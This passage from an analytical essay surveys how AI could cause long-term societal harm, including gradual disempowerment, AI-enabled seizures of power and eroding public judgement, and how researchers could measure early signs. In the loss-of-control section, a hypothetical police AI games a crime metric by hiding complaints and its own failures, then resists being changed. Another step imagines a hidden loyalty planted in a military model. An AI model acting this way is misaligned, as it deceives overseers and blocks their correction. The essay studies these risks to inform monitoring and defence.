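The second reply concerns AI that improves itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario, a company develops superintelligence in a relatively isolated laboratory, whereas in Narayanan and Kapoor's account each advance depends on feedback from using AI in the world. Alexander sees self-improvement as the main point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better technical design would not remove external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They admit in a footnote, however, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. In 2025 they judged that the field was nowhere close to it, but AI systems already help with AI research, so anyone who relies on that judgement should keep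 checking it.

Electricity may also be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread. Factories had to install wiring and motors, whereas an AI company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but argue that people still need time to change their habits, and organisations need longer. Historical comparisons can't settle how fast AI will spread, which is a good reason to measure how people use it and what for.

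The normal-technology view is therefore a better argument against detailed plans for superintelligence than against research on society. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to make reducing uncertainty a "first-rate policy goal" and society to become more resilient to unforeseen harms. If the effects of AI depend on how institutions respond, someone needs to study those responses. The institution itself is usually the best place to start. A tax authority knows how long it took to replace its last computer system and which laws it would have to change to replace the next one. The slowness of institutions is mainly a reason to give them the staff and the duty to study their own ability to adapt.

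### Changes that are hard to undo

Waiting is more dangerous when mistakes are hard to undo, as in Collingridge's dilemma. Iluobe and Selvan argue that arrangements for governing AI, like the technology itself, become difficult to reverse once established. The extreme case would be gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work that gave it to them. In a newsletter, the Institute for Law & AI claims that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should find the case for radical efforts to preserve society's options "overwhelmingly strong".

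Precautions can also be hard to undo. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. By contrast, when a wave of terrorism after the invention of dynamite led to expanded FBI surveillance, the country accepted it. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls on which AI models companies may release could permanently extend government power over what people build, publish and research.

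They would demand stronger justification for measures that act on harms that have not yet occurred, restrict people not directly responsible for those harms, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. An emergency order banning the publication of powerful models would do all three. A study of whether hospitals could still function after withdrawing an AI system would do only the first, and it would restrict nobody. An institute can therefore accept most of their case against drastic controls and still do its research.

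In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) offers a principle for deciding what deserves such research: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. In 1986 managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage the booster seals, and the crew of seven died.

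Price borrows a comparison from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one is so dangerous. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Deciding whether to investigate a long-term risk is more like the emergency room's decision, since a false alarm wastes some money and researchers' time. Deciding whether to ban a technology is often more like the court's.

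Price's principle faces a common objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging: anyone could demand resources by describing a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But he accepts that there are major figures on both sides, and his principle gives a funder no way to divide a budget among several possible disasters. It also applies most clearly to human extinction, his main concern. A lasting decline in the quality of a country's courts would be serious but much smaller, so a funder would need better evidence that it is probable before giving it the same attention.

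The danger of irreversible change is a reason to start early, though not necessarily in a new organisation. Officials negotiating a hospital's software contract can require a way out of it years before an institute could prove that the hospital needs one. But they may not have anyone who can tell them which dependencies would be hardest to escape.

### Whether long-term concern takes attention from present harms

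In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Price quotes its complaint about "fearmongering narratives" and its suggestion that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. He replies that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss leading AI scientists' concerns with the certainty that so large a risk demands, and he sees no reason why society cannot care about both kinds of risk. His reply answers the charge that long-term risks do not merit serious discussion, but it does not settle whether spending time and money on them takes resources from present harms.

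Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of this claim. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total and hypotheses registered in advance. All three included American participants, and the second also included British participants. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

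The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows their effects on that concern, with significance judged after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

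| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Up 0.18, significant | Up 0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Up 0.36, not significant | Up 0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | Down 0.42, just short of significance | Up 0.11, not significant |

Only the fall in perceived impact fits the distraction claim. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause immediate harms. In every group, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. These results are good evidence against a large and immediate loss of public concern,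 but they do not rule out a small loss or one that builds up over years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Another study suggests that warnings about extinction persuade the public less than either camp might suppose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They also report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about suicides linked to AI appeared in August 2025. The researchers work for advocacy and communications groups and wanted messages that would mobilise people,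 so they measured how persuasive each message was rather than how important each risk is.

Both studies concern the public, but the distraction claim is also about officials and funders. People can worry about two risks at once, whereas a ministry that spends money on one has less to spend on the other. Existing institutions offer examples on both sides. The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its 2026 edition to emerging risks, though partly because other bodies cover the topics it dropped. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, added misinformation and labour markets to its work on dangerous capabilities. The official African documents that Iluobe and Selvan read barely mentioned long-term risks, so those risks had hardly displaced present harms.

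To test whether attention to long-term risk takes money and legislative time away from present harms, researchers could count parliamentary hearings, research grants and regulators' staff by topic before and after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, when long-term risk received a great deal of attention. They would also need to check whether the totals had grown, since work on present harms could receive more money but a smaller share. Until there is evidence either way, a government could avoid the worst of the problem by funding a long-term programme separately from the regulators who handle complaints about today's systems.

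### The public-good argument and whose questions count

Research on society-wide effects is often what economists call a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. Suppose a bank spent £2 million to learn that its trading agents and its rivals' would all sell at once in a crisis. Every bank and pension saver could benefit from the finding, but only that bank would have paid for it, and it might face new regulation as a result. Each bank therefore has a reason to wait for another to do the research.

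Academic disciplines have a similar problem, since a labour economist can build a career on wages but may gain little from a joint study of wages, courts and elections. Some evidence suggests that too little of this work is done. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that social scientists, with some exceptions, especially in economics, had been slow to pay attention to AI. Weidinger and colleagues attribute the concentration on capability tests partly to the evaluations that developers publish when they announce new models. Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments underinvest in resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while the executive can restrict a few companies on its own authority.

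All of this is consistent with the public-good argument, but none of it measures incentives directly. Yet a company did pay for some of this knowledge, since Weidinger and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind when they called for evaluations of AI's effects on society, and political scientists at a university ran the experiments on distraction. The argument supports the claim that too little of this research will be done, not that nobody will do it.

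Governments can often correct an undersupply of research with grants. They fund research on many diseases without founding an institute for each. A three-year grant would suit a study of how a school uses AI tutors, but it would be less well suited to a study that follows refused mortgage applicants and their children for 20 years, or to a team that has to combine evidence from several ministries whenever a minister asks. In the last two cases, someone has to keep the same data and staff for longer than a grant lasts.

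Research funders also choose the questions, and so far most institutions that study advanced AI are in rich countries. Their concerns can look like a luxury to people in poorer countries. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks access to ordinary electricity. They examined 13 national AI strategies and rated all of them as giving high emphasis to development, but rated six low on safety. A government that needs clinics and power stations may reasonably put those ahead of a risk that researchers elsewhere consider important but uncertain.

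Iluobe and Selvan think this explanation is incomplete, because disinformation and surveillance are already problems in African countries. They also suggest that large technology firms help decide which issues governments prioritise, so a strategy that plays down risk may not reflect what the country's people want. Their evidence cannot settle this, because they relied on reading and coding documents, and official speeches show how governments present AI in public rather than what they spend or what citizens prefer. Still, they want African governments to give structural risks more attention and to help set the rules, so they do not treat the objection about rich countries' priorities as a reason to reject long-term research.

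African countries currently have little say in how AI is developed or tested for safety. According to sources that Iluobe and Selvan cite, Africa produces less than 0.5 per cent of the world's machine-learning and large language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to places with different languages, weaker infrastructure and fewer regulators. An institute in London could therefore publish findings that are free to everyone but useful mainly to countries like Britain. Adding an African case study at the end would not fix this, because the research questions would already have been chosen. A researcher in Nairobi might begin by asking what happens to a health service if a foreign company withdraws a model the service relies on. She might also count the lives lost when a useful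 system arrives late, which a programme that studies only risk could easily leave out.

### A separate institute or a wider remit

Existing institutions could do most of this work if their remits were widened. Central banks can study interactions among trading agents, ministries can plan for their own slow adaptation, and procurement officials can keep contracts reversible. They have the data and the legal powers, and a new institute would need years to acquire either. A new institute might also do harm if ministries came to treat long-term effects as the institute's job instead of their own.

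The case for a separate institute is strongest where the public-good argument and the argument from interaction both apply. Suppose AI reduces entry-level hiring, lenders turn down young people with thin work records, and income tax receipts fall in the same towns. The labour ministry, the financial regulator and the tax authority might each see only a modest change in its own field. None would have much reason to fund a study of all three changes together, or to continue it for 20 years. Existing bodies could form a joint unit, but each would be tempted to recall its staff whenever a more urgent problem arose.

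A government unsure whether it needs an institute could first try the joint unit, with a fixed budget for three years and a few questions that cross departmental boundaries. If the government wants the results to be useful outside rich countries, it could let people from those other countries choose some of the questions. If the unit kept its staff and answered the questions, the case for a new organisation would be much weaker. But three years is a long time if AI advances quickly, so the unit would have to start collecting data that a successor could use.

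## How long-term harm could come about

A worry such as "AI could undermine democracy" is too vague to check. To study it, researchers have to turn it into a causal chain, a series of steps from a cause to a harm, each of which could be false. They can then identify the assumptions behind each step, the most doubtful step, and the first signs that would be visible if the chain had already begun.

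### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. A decisive risk is one of an abrupt, large-scale event. For example, in a thought experiment Bostrom made famous, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people so they cannot switch it off, then turns everything it can reach into paperclips. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions until a further shock causes society to collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

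Systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, can show how small disruptions could add up by tracing a disturbance through four stages. Suppose several banks use the same AI model to assess borrowers, and an update makes the model too pessimistic about small manufacturers. This fault is the initial disturbance. It spreads when all the banks refuse credit to the same firms. It then grows, because firms without credit stop paying their suppliers, the suppliers default, and those defaults lead the model to reject more borrowers. Finally, the economy may cross a threshold, after which restoring the old model does not bring back the factories that have closed.

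In the decisive chain, a single system that can reach every part of society causes the damage. In the accumulative chain, many systems each damage a particular part, and the effects combine. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends international monitoring of the most advanced AI development to address decisive risk, and a network of bodies to address accumulative risk, with each body watching one sector and sharing what it finds.

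She illustrates the accumulative chain with a scenario set in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fabricated news has made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals hack internet-connected refrigerators and mirrors in people's homes to steal identities. Society still functions until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets then collapse, riots break out, and distrust hampers every attempt to restore order. Governments preoccupied with their own crises cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

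The figures are invented, and the ending does not isolate the effect of fragility. Kasirzadeh writes that once society is fragile enough, a modest disturbance could bring it down, but an attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A better scenario would describe a blackout that today's institutions could survive, then show which of the earlier losses would make it fatal.

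Kasirzadeh answers two objections to the accumulative hypothesis. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or a permanent decline. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weaker evidence that they do permanent damage, since most of those economies recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She replies that the model is complex because the world is, and that this helps researchers decide what to monitor. However, she acknowledges in a footnote that researchers still have to build and validate models of these interactions, and that nobody yet knows which early warnings would show that a threshold is near. An institute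 can therefore use the hypothesis to decide what to monitor, but not to judge how close a society is to collapse.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes a precedent from finance for a slow loss of resilience. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was dramatic enough to prompt stricter rules until reserves had fallen too far. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop comparable measures of how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

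She also explains why a government might never act on an accumulative risk. The precautionary principle is, roughly, that governments should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. A ministry that considers one AI system at a time will see a clear benefit and a tiny added risk each time, so it will approve every system. If it considered all the systems together, it might see a strong reason for caution. The principle includes no rule for choosing between these two approaches.

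In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a more basic objection to both Kasirzadeh's scenario and the theory of gradual disempowerment. He argues that in both, every feedback makes matters worse and nobody mounts serious opposition, whereas in the past people have organised to promote, resist or redirect new technologies. Kasirzadeh leaves some room for recovery. Her diagram of accumulating risk zigzags, and she mentions negative feedback (reactions that dampen a disturbance). But when citizens in her scenario resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it. Jedlička's objection is therefore stronger against the scenario than against the hypothesis. An institute could also use it to ask, at every step of a chain, who would try to stop it and whether they would have the means.

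### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system seeks power and there is no sudden jump in capabilities. They say institutions serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people to function, as the state depends on taxpayers.

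Long-term harm could start with competition. A firm that lets AI systems make decisions faster than its managers can check them may take business from a firm that insists on checking. As other firms follow, wages make up less of national income, so households have less to spend and companies have less reason to produce what households want. The government can tax the profits and share them out, but people then depend on the state for their income, while the state depends less on them and becomes less answerable to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this reliance on the state as shifting the burden.

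People might remain comfortable for a long time while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose their share of influence. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford to survive. An institute that used only that pathway would watch for poverty and could miss a country where people kept their incomes but gradually lost influence.

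Simple arithmetic can test the link between work and state revenue. Suppose a country has an output of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. (Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at about 60 per cent for over a century.) The government taxes labour income at 35 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, so it collects 21 from labour and 6 from capital. Labour therefore provides 78 per cent of the total revenue of 27. The table shows what happens if labour income falls to 30, and two ways of restoring the lost revenue.

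| Case | Labour income | Capital income | Revenue | Share of revenue from labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 27 | 78% |
| Labour income halves | 30 | 70 | 21 | 50% |
| The same, with output 29% higher | 38.6 | 90 | 27 | 50% |
| The same, with capital taxed at 23.6% instead | 30 | 70 | 27 | 39% |

After labour income halves, the government collects 21 for every 100 of output. Output would have to grow by about 29 per cent for it to collect 27 again at the same tax rates. It loses revenue only because it taxes capital more lightly than labour.

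Neither remedy makes the state depend on workers as much as it did before. Growth leaves labour's share of revenue at 50 per cent, and the higher tax on capital lowers it to 39 per cent. A finance ministry that watched only total revenue could report a full recovery even though the change that worries Kulveit and colleagues had worsened. The example is very simple and leaves out sales taxes, companies that move their profits abroad, and the capital income that workers receive through their pensions.

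The argument is weakest in assuming that people who supply less of the revenue also lose political influence, which the arithmetic does not show. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the example of rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar income. These states need less from their citizens, who take less part in politics. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and politicians in many countries compete for the votes of pensioners, who pay less tax than workers. Losing the tax link may therefore matter much less where elections and courts are already strong. Researchers could compare countries before and after they discovered oil, though even oil states that could do without taxpayers have still needed human officials and soldiers.

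Economists also disagree about an earlier step, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many of their disputes depend on whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. Earlier waves of automation caused hardship for displaced workers, but strong gains in real wages often followed. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may compete with people across nearly all mental work. Rising wages would not refute this argument, because in the model they present, wages grow at first but then collapse before automation is complete. Better evidence against it would be many new kinds of work that AI could not soon take over.

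Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon have, so the first sign could be a drop in training spending and in enrolment in some courses, before wages fall. They also propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

### Seizing power without people's cooperation

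If most workers in a country lost their income, large protests would probably follow. Protests restrain a government partly because it needs police and soldiers willing to confront the crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. Those people can refuse an order, and a government that harms the communities they come from risks a coup. If AI systems did the surveillance, policing and fighting, a leader would need far less cooperation from people.

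Gradual disempowerment needs no plan, but a seizure of power does. The chain might look like this:

1. AI systems become capable enough to replace many of the soldiers, police and officials whom a ruler needs.
2. A small group gains control over whom those systems obey. A president might order military systems that answer to him alone, or an engineer might hide a loyalty in a model that the army later buys.
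3. The group orders something unlawful, such as the arrest of judges, and the systems carry it out.
4. Courts, rival forces and foreign governments fail to stop the group in time.
5. The group uses the same systems to stay in power.

In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argue that a small group could gain power suddenly or gradually. They compare a sudden takeover to the Spanish conquests in America, which succeeded partly through superior technology. In the gradual version, people can no longer earn a living by working, and the few who own most of the capital control the future. A company with more data, computing power and talent builds better products, wins more customers and can then buy more of all three. Because this gradual concentration need not involve breaking any law, an institute that watched only for unlawful orders would miss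 it.

AI might also make power easier to keep. Dictators die, and their successors may want something different. Clarke and Whittlestone note that a group could instead program AI systems to pursue the same goals for a very long time.

The third and fourth steps in the planned seizure are the most doubtful. Developers could train military systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the restraint that soldiers used to provide. Other groups might have equally capable AI and use it to resist. An army also needs people to repair vehicles and load ships until robots can do that work, so the danger could come much later than one would expect from advances in software alone.

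Jedlička takes a further reply from a book on war and technology by the historian Roland, who describes a new technology as an open door. People still decide whether to go through it, so no military technology forces a society to use it in a particular way. This is a good answer to the claim that AI makes tyranny inevitable. It is less reassuring if a few people no longer need anyone else's cooperation, because they might then decide for everyone.

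The first observable sign would probably be in contracts and access rules. An auditor could ask who can change a military system's instructions, whether anyone outside the chain of command reviews those changes, and what the system does in a test when an officer gives it an unlawful order. The audit might miss a loyalty that someone had deliberately hidden in the system, so a clean result would not rule out this route.

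### Losing shared knowledge and independent judgement

People have to agree that a seizure of power is under way before they can resist it. Any society relies on many facts that most people accept without checking, such as who won an election or whether tap water is safe. It also relies on some people being able to check those facts. AI could weaken both the shared acceptance of such facts and the ability to check them.

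Clarke and Whittlestone describe how shared knowledge might erode even if nobody intended it. Charities, companies and political parties might all use AI tools to tailor their arguments to each reader. Each tool might serve a reasonable cause, but together they could split the public into communities that trust different sources and seldom talk to one another. People who know that convincing fakes are common may also stop believing accurate reports. During a pandemic, too few people might then follow a health ministry's correct advice.

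Kulveit and colleagues add a longer-term concern about culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such ideas circulating without human believers. An early example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of instructions can now make other companies' models behave similarly.

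The second half of this route begins when people let AI do their thinking. As they practise less, they become worse at noticing its mistakes. Eventually their organisation may have nobody left who can tell whether the AI is right, and so have to follow its advice.

Some evidence supports the early steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower three months after they began using AI. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Another study of 666 people found that heavier users of AI scored lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. That finding is weaker because the participants assessed themselves, and people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more.

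None of these studies shows that a whole society's judgement is declining, and this gap is the weakest point in the argument. Losing a skill does little harm if the machine is reliable or if someone else keeps the skill. Few people worry, for example, that calculators have made us worse at long division. Unlike a calculator, AI can be wrong in unpredictable ways, so the danger depends on how many people can still recognise a bad answer.

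AI may also improve public knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of systems that make medicine and science easier to understand and help people discuss divisive subjects constructively. Researchers have already used machine learning to predict the spread of Zika and COVID-19. AI's overall effect on public knowledge could therefore be good or bad, and an institute should not present harm as established.

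A hospital could look for the first sign by having doctors read some scans without AI every six months. It could also plant errors in the AI's output and count how many the doctors caught. If the AI became more accurate while doctors caught fewer of its remaining mistakes, patients might do better on average even as the hospital lost its ability to cope with a serious fault. For shared knowledge, the corresponding sign would be people losing trust in accurate sources as well as false ones.

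### AI systems escaping human control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both cases where people passively give up control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it. The passive version is close to gradual disempowerment. The active version requires systems that can undermine human control and that do so, either because someone designed them to or because of a technical fault.

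A company could unintentionally build an AI system that resists its own developers. Clarke and Whittlestone explain that developers adjust a modern AI system's parameters many times until it scores well on a training objective, rather than writing a goal into it directly. Several different goals could produce the same high score in training but lead to very different behaviour later.

In one proposed scenario, police forces train AI systems to minimise reported crime. At first reported crime falls and policing seems to improve, so the police train fewer detectives. But a system can also lower the figure by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures, and more capable systems are better at this. By the time officials grow suspicious, they cannot run the police without AI. Eventually the systems oppose any attempt to change them, because reported crime would rise if people took back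 control.

Most steps in this chain could happen without the AI seeking power. A system could hide complaints simply because it had found that this was an easy way to score well, and police officers under pressure to meet targets have sometimes manipulated crime figures too. The last step is the weakest, because to oppose the officials, a system would have to recognise that they planned to change it, work out how to stop them and do so without anyone noticing.

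Those who expect advanced AI to pursue goals that harm humanity often rely on two claims, which Kasirzadeh summarises. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals would still share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. A common reply is that a system intelligent enough to outwit humanity would understand that people who asked it to make paperclips did not want the whole world turned into them. Defenders answer that a system could understand what people want without wanting it too. Both sides are reasoning about systems that do not yet exist, and neither can show by argument alone which goals training will produce.

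Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, but *The Singapore Consensus* noted broad agreement in 2025 that general-purpose AI lacked the capabilities for it. AI agents have since broken into real networks, so an institute should check that judgement against current systems before repeating it. Breaking into a network is still much easier than permanently escaping the control of the people who run the data centres.

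In the policing example, an early sign would be a growing gap between reported crime and the crime people mention when surveys ask whether they have been victims. The surveys would have to stay outside the AI systems' control. Similarly, if an AI system handles complaints for a benefits office, the office could telephone some of the people whose cases the system has marked as resolved. A system interfering with such a check would be a worse sign.

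### Checking for missing routes

An institute that starts from the scenarios its staff already know could easily miss a route. To check for gaps, it can use Clarke and Whittlestone's survey of the literature on AI's effects on society, which groups the possible lasting effects into five areas and lists benefits as well as harms. The table compares these areas with the four routes above.

| Area | Possible lasting harm | Possible lasting benefit | Do the four routes cover it? |
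|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Easier production of dangerous pathogens | Cures for disease, better energy storage | No |
| Cooperation | Automated military decisions escalate a crisis | Better translation, agreements that others can verify | No |
| Power | Wealth and political control stay with a few people | Economic growth that reduces poverty | Yes |
| Epistemics (how people form and test beliefs) | People stop trusting sources and cannot solve shared problems | Earlier warning of epidemics, help with reasoning | Yes |
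| Values | AI systems with unintended goals determine the future | People gain more control over their future | Partly |

The comparison shows that two routes are missing, one scientific and one military. The scientific route runs from faster biological research to a pathogen that a small group could make with little expertise. Rules might not keep up, because companies know more about new technologies than governments do and can pay higher salaries to the people who understand them. The military route could begin with two countries automating their border patrols. If the systems fired on each other by mistake, commanders would have little time to find out what had happened before their governments had to respond. Other institutions already work on both dangers, but someone still has to study how these dangers would interact with the slower routes.

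In discussing values, Clarke and Whittlestone argue that competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice has. Japan's rulers largely eliminated firearms and preserved a samurai-dominated social order for over 200 years, but had to readopt the weapons in the nineteenth century to resist Western colonisation. A country that preferred to keep people in charge of its courts or army might face similar pressure from rivals that relied on AI instead. Clarke and Whittlestone also suggest that AI might ease such pressure by helping rivals make credible commitments to each other.

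Even the list of five areas is incomplete. Clarke and Whittlestone looked for effects that would still matter in roughly a hundred years, so damage lasting 30 years could fall outside their survey. They also worked from literature available in 2022, so they would have missed any route that no one had yet described. Kulveit and colleagues discuss AI companions taking over the roles of friends, partners and therapists, which does not fit neatly into any of the five areas.

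### How the routes feed one another

Redistribution is a natural response to job losses, but it would give the state economic power over people who had little bargaining power left. A group that then seized the state would control most citizens' incomes as well as the police. To seize power, the group would have to trust its AI systems with tasks that people might refuse, and it would have few people left to check what the systems did. If those systems had goals that their developers had not intended, the group might lose control of them soon after taking power. A public that no longer trusted official statistics might dismiss the early signs of all this.

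The routes can also work against one another. A wave of layoffs might bring to power a government that protects jobs, and a failed coup might persuade parliament to limit military AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such responses would be enough, because companies that profit from automation could use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička thinks such conflict is likely and could reverse or redirect a trend. Neither can say in general which side would win. An institute could study particular cases, such as how unions and voters responded when a large employer replaced its staff with AI.

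People's reactions to what they expect AI to do could also cause harm. Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation of transformative AI rather than by the technology itself. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they might now have too few and have to rely on AI whether or not it was good enough. An institute that published a confident forecast of job losses could discourage students from learning skills that employers still needed.

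An institute could begin by studying the loss of people who can still do a job without AI, since several of the paths to long-term harm involve it. These people have some bargaining power over employers and governments. They can refuse an unlawful order, notice a model's mistakes and take over when someone has to switch it off. Counting them in each hospital, court and ministry would be slow, but researchers could start now. Keeping them would cost money, and the organisations under the most competitive pressure would have the strongest reason to let them go.

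## Measuring effects already under way

Counting the people who can still do a job without AI would take years, but payroll records already show whether employers hire beginners to learn those jobs. Because these records describe the present, they help assess long-term risk only if researchers can say which step of a causal chain they measure and what else could have produced the figures.

### Jobs for young workers

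In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

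This does not mean that 19 per cent of young people lost their jobs, because the exposed occupations provided about 57 per cent of the age group's employment in November 2022. The table applies the changes to 1,000 young workers.

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 570 | 507 | Down 11% |
| Three least exposed groups | 430 | 473 | Up 10% |
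| All | 1,000 | 980 | Down 2% |

The age group lost only about 20 jobs per 1,000, because growth elsewhere offset most of the decline. That growth may also have widened the gap. If people who would have become junior programmers started in less exposed occupations instead, they lowered the first row and raised the second, although they all found work. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their job losses barely affect total employment, which rose by about 6 per cent.

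The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. This helps explain why Wu could report in September 2026 that graduate unemployment had not spiked. A firm that stops recruiting puts nobody out of work. The graduates it would have hired may find another job, stay in education or give up looking, and the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking. The absence of a spike is therefore weak evidence against a slow change in who gets trained, though a spike would have been good evidence of sudden displacement.

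Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, which makes the results harder to interpret. In their main regression, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but by only 9 once they allowed for education. Education could be a rival explanation, for example if the pandemic left graduates with weaker skills. But AI could also affect graduates more because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, and allowing for education would then remove part of AI's effect, so the two estimates are best read as a range.

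The pandemic also complicates measurement, because occupations exposed to AI boomed and then fell back. But by November 2022 they had returned roughly to their earlier position relative to other occupations. Young people's employment in them kept falling behind for more than three years afterwards, which is longer than a simple correction should have lasted.

The sample may not represent the country either. It follows firms that existed throughout the period and includes few with under ten employees, so it could miss young people who now work at start-ups. In a large national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 percentage points, compared with 13 in the payroll records. The results are close for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. They differ most for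 education, health and public administration. The evidence is therefore much better for office work than for the whole economy.

### The remote-work explanation

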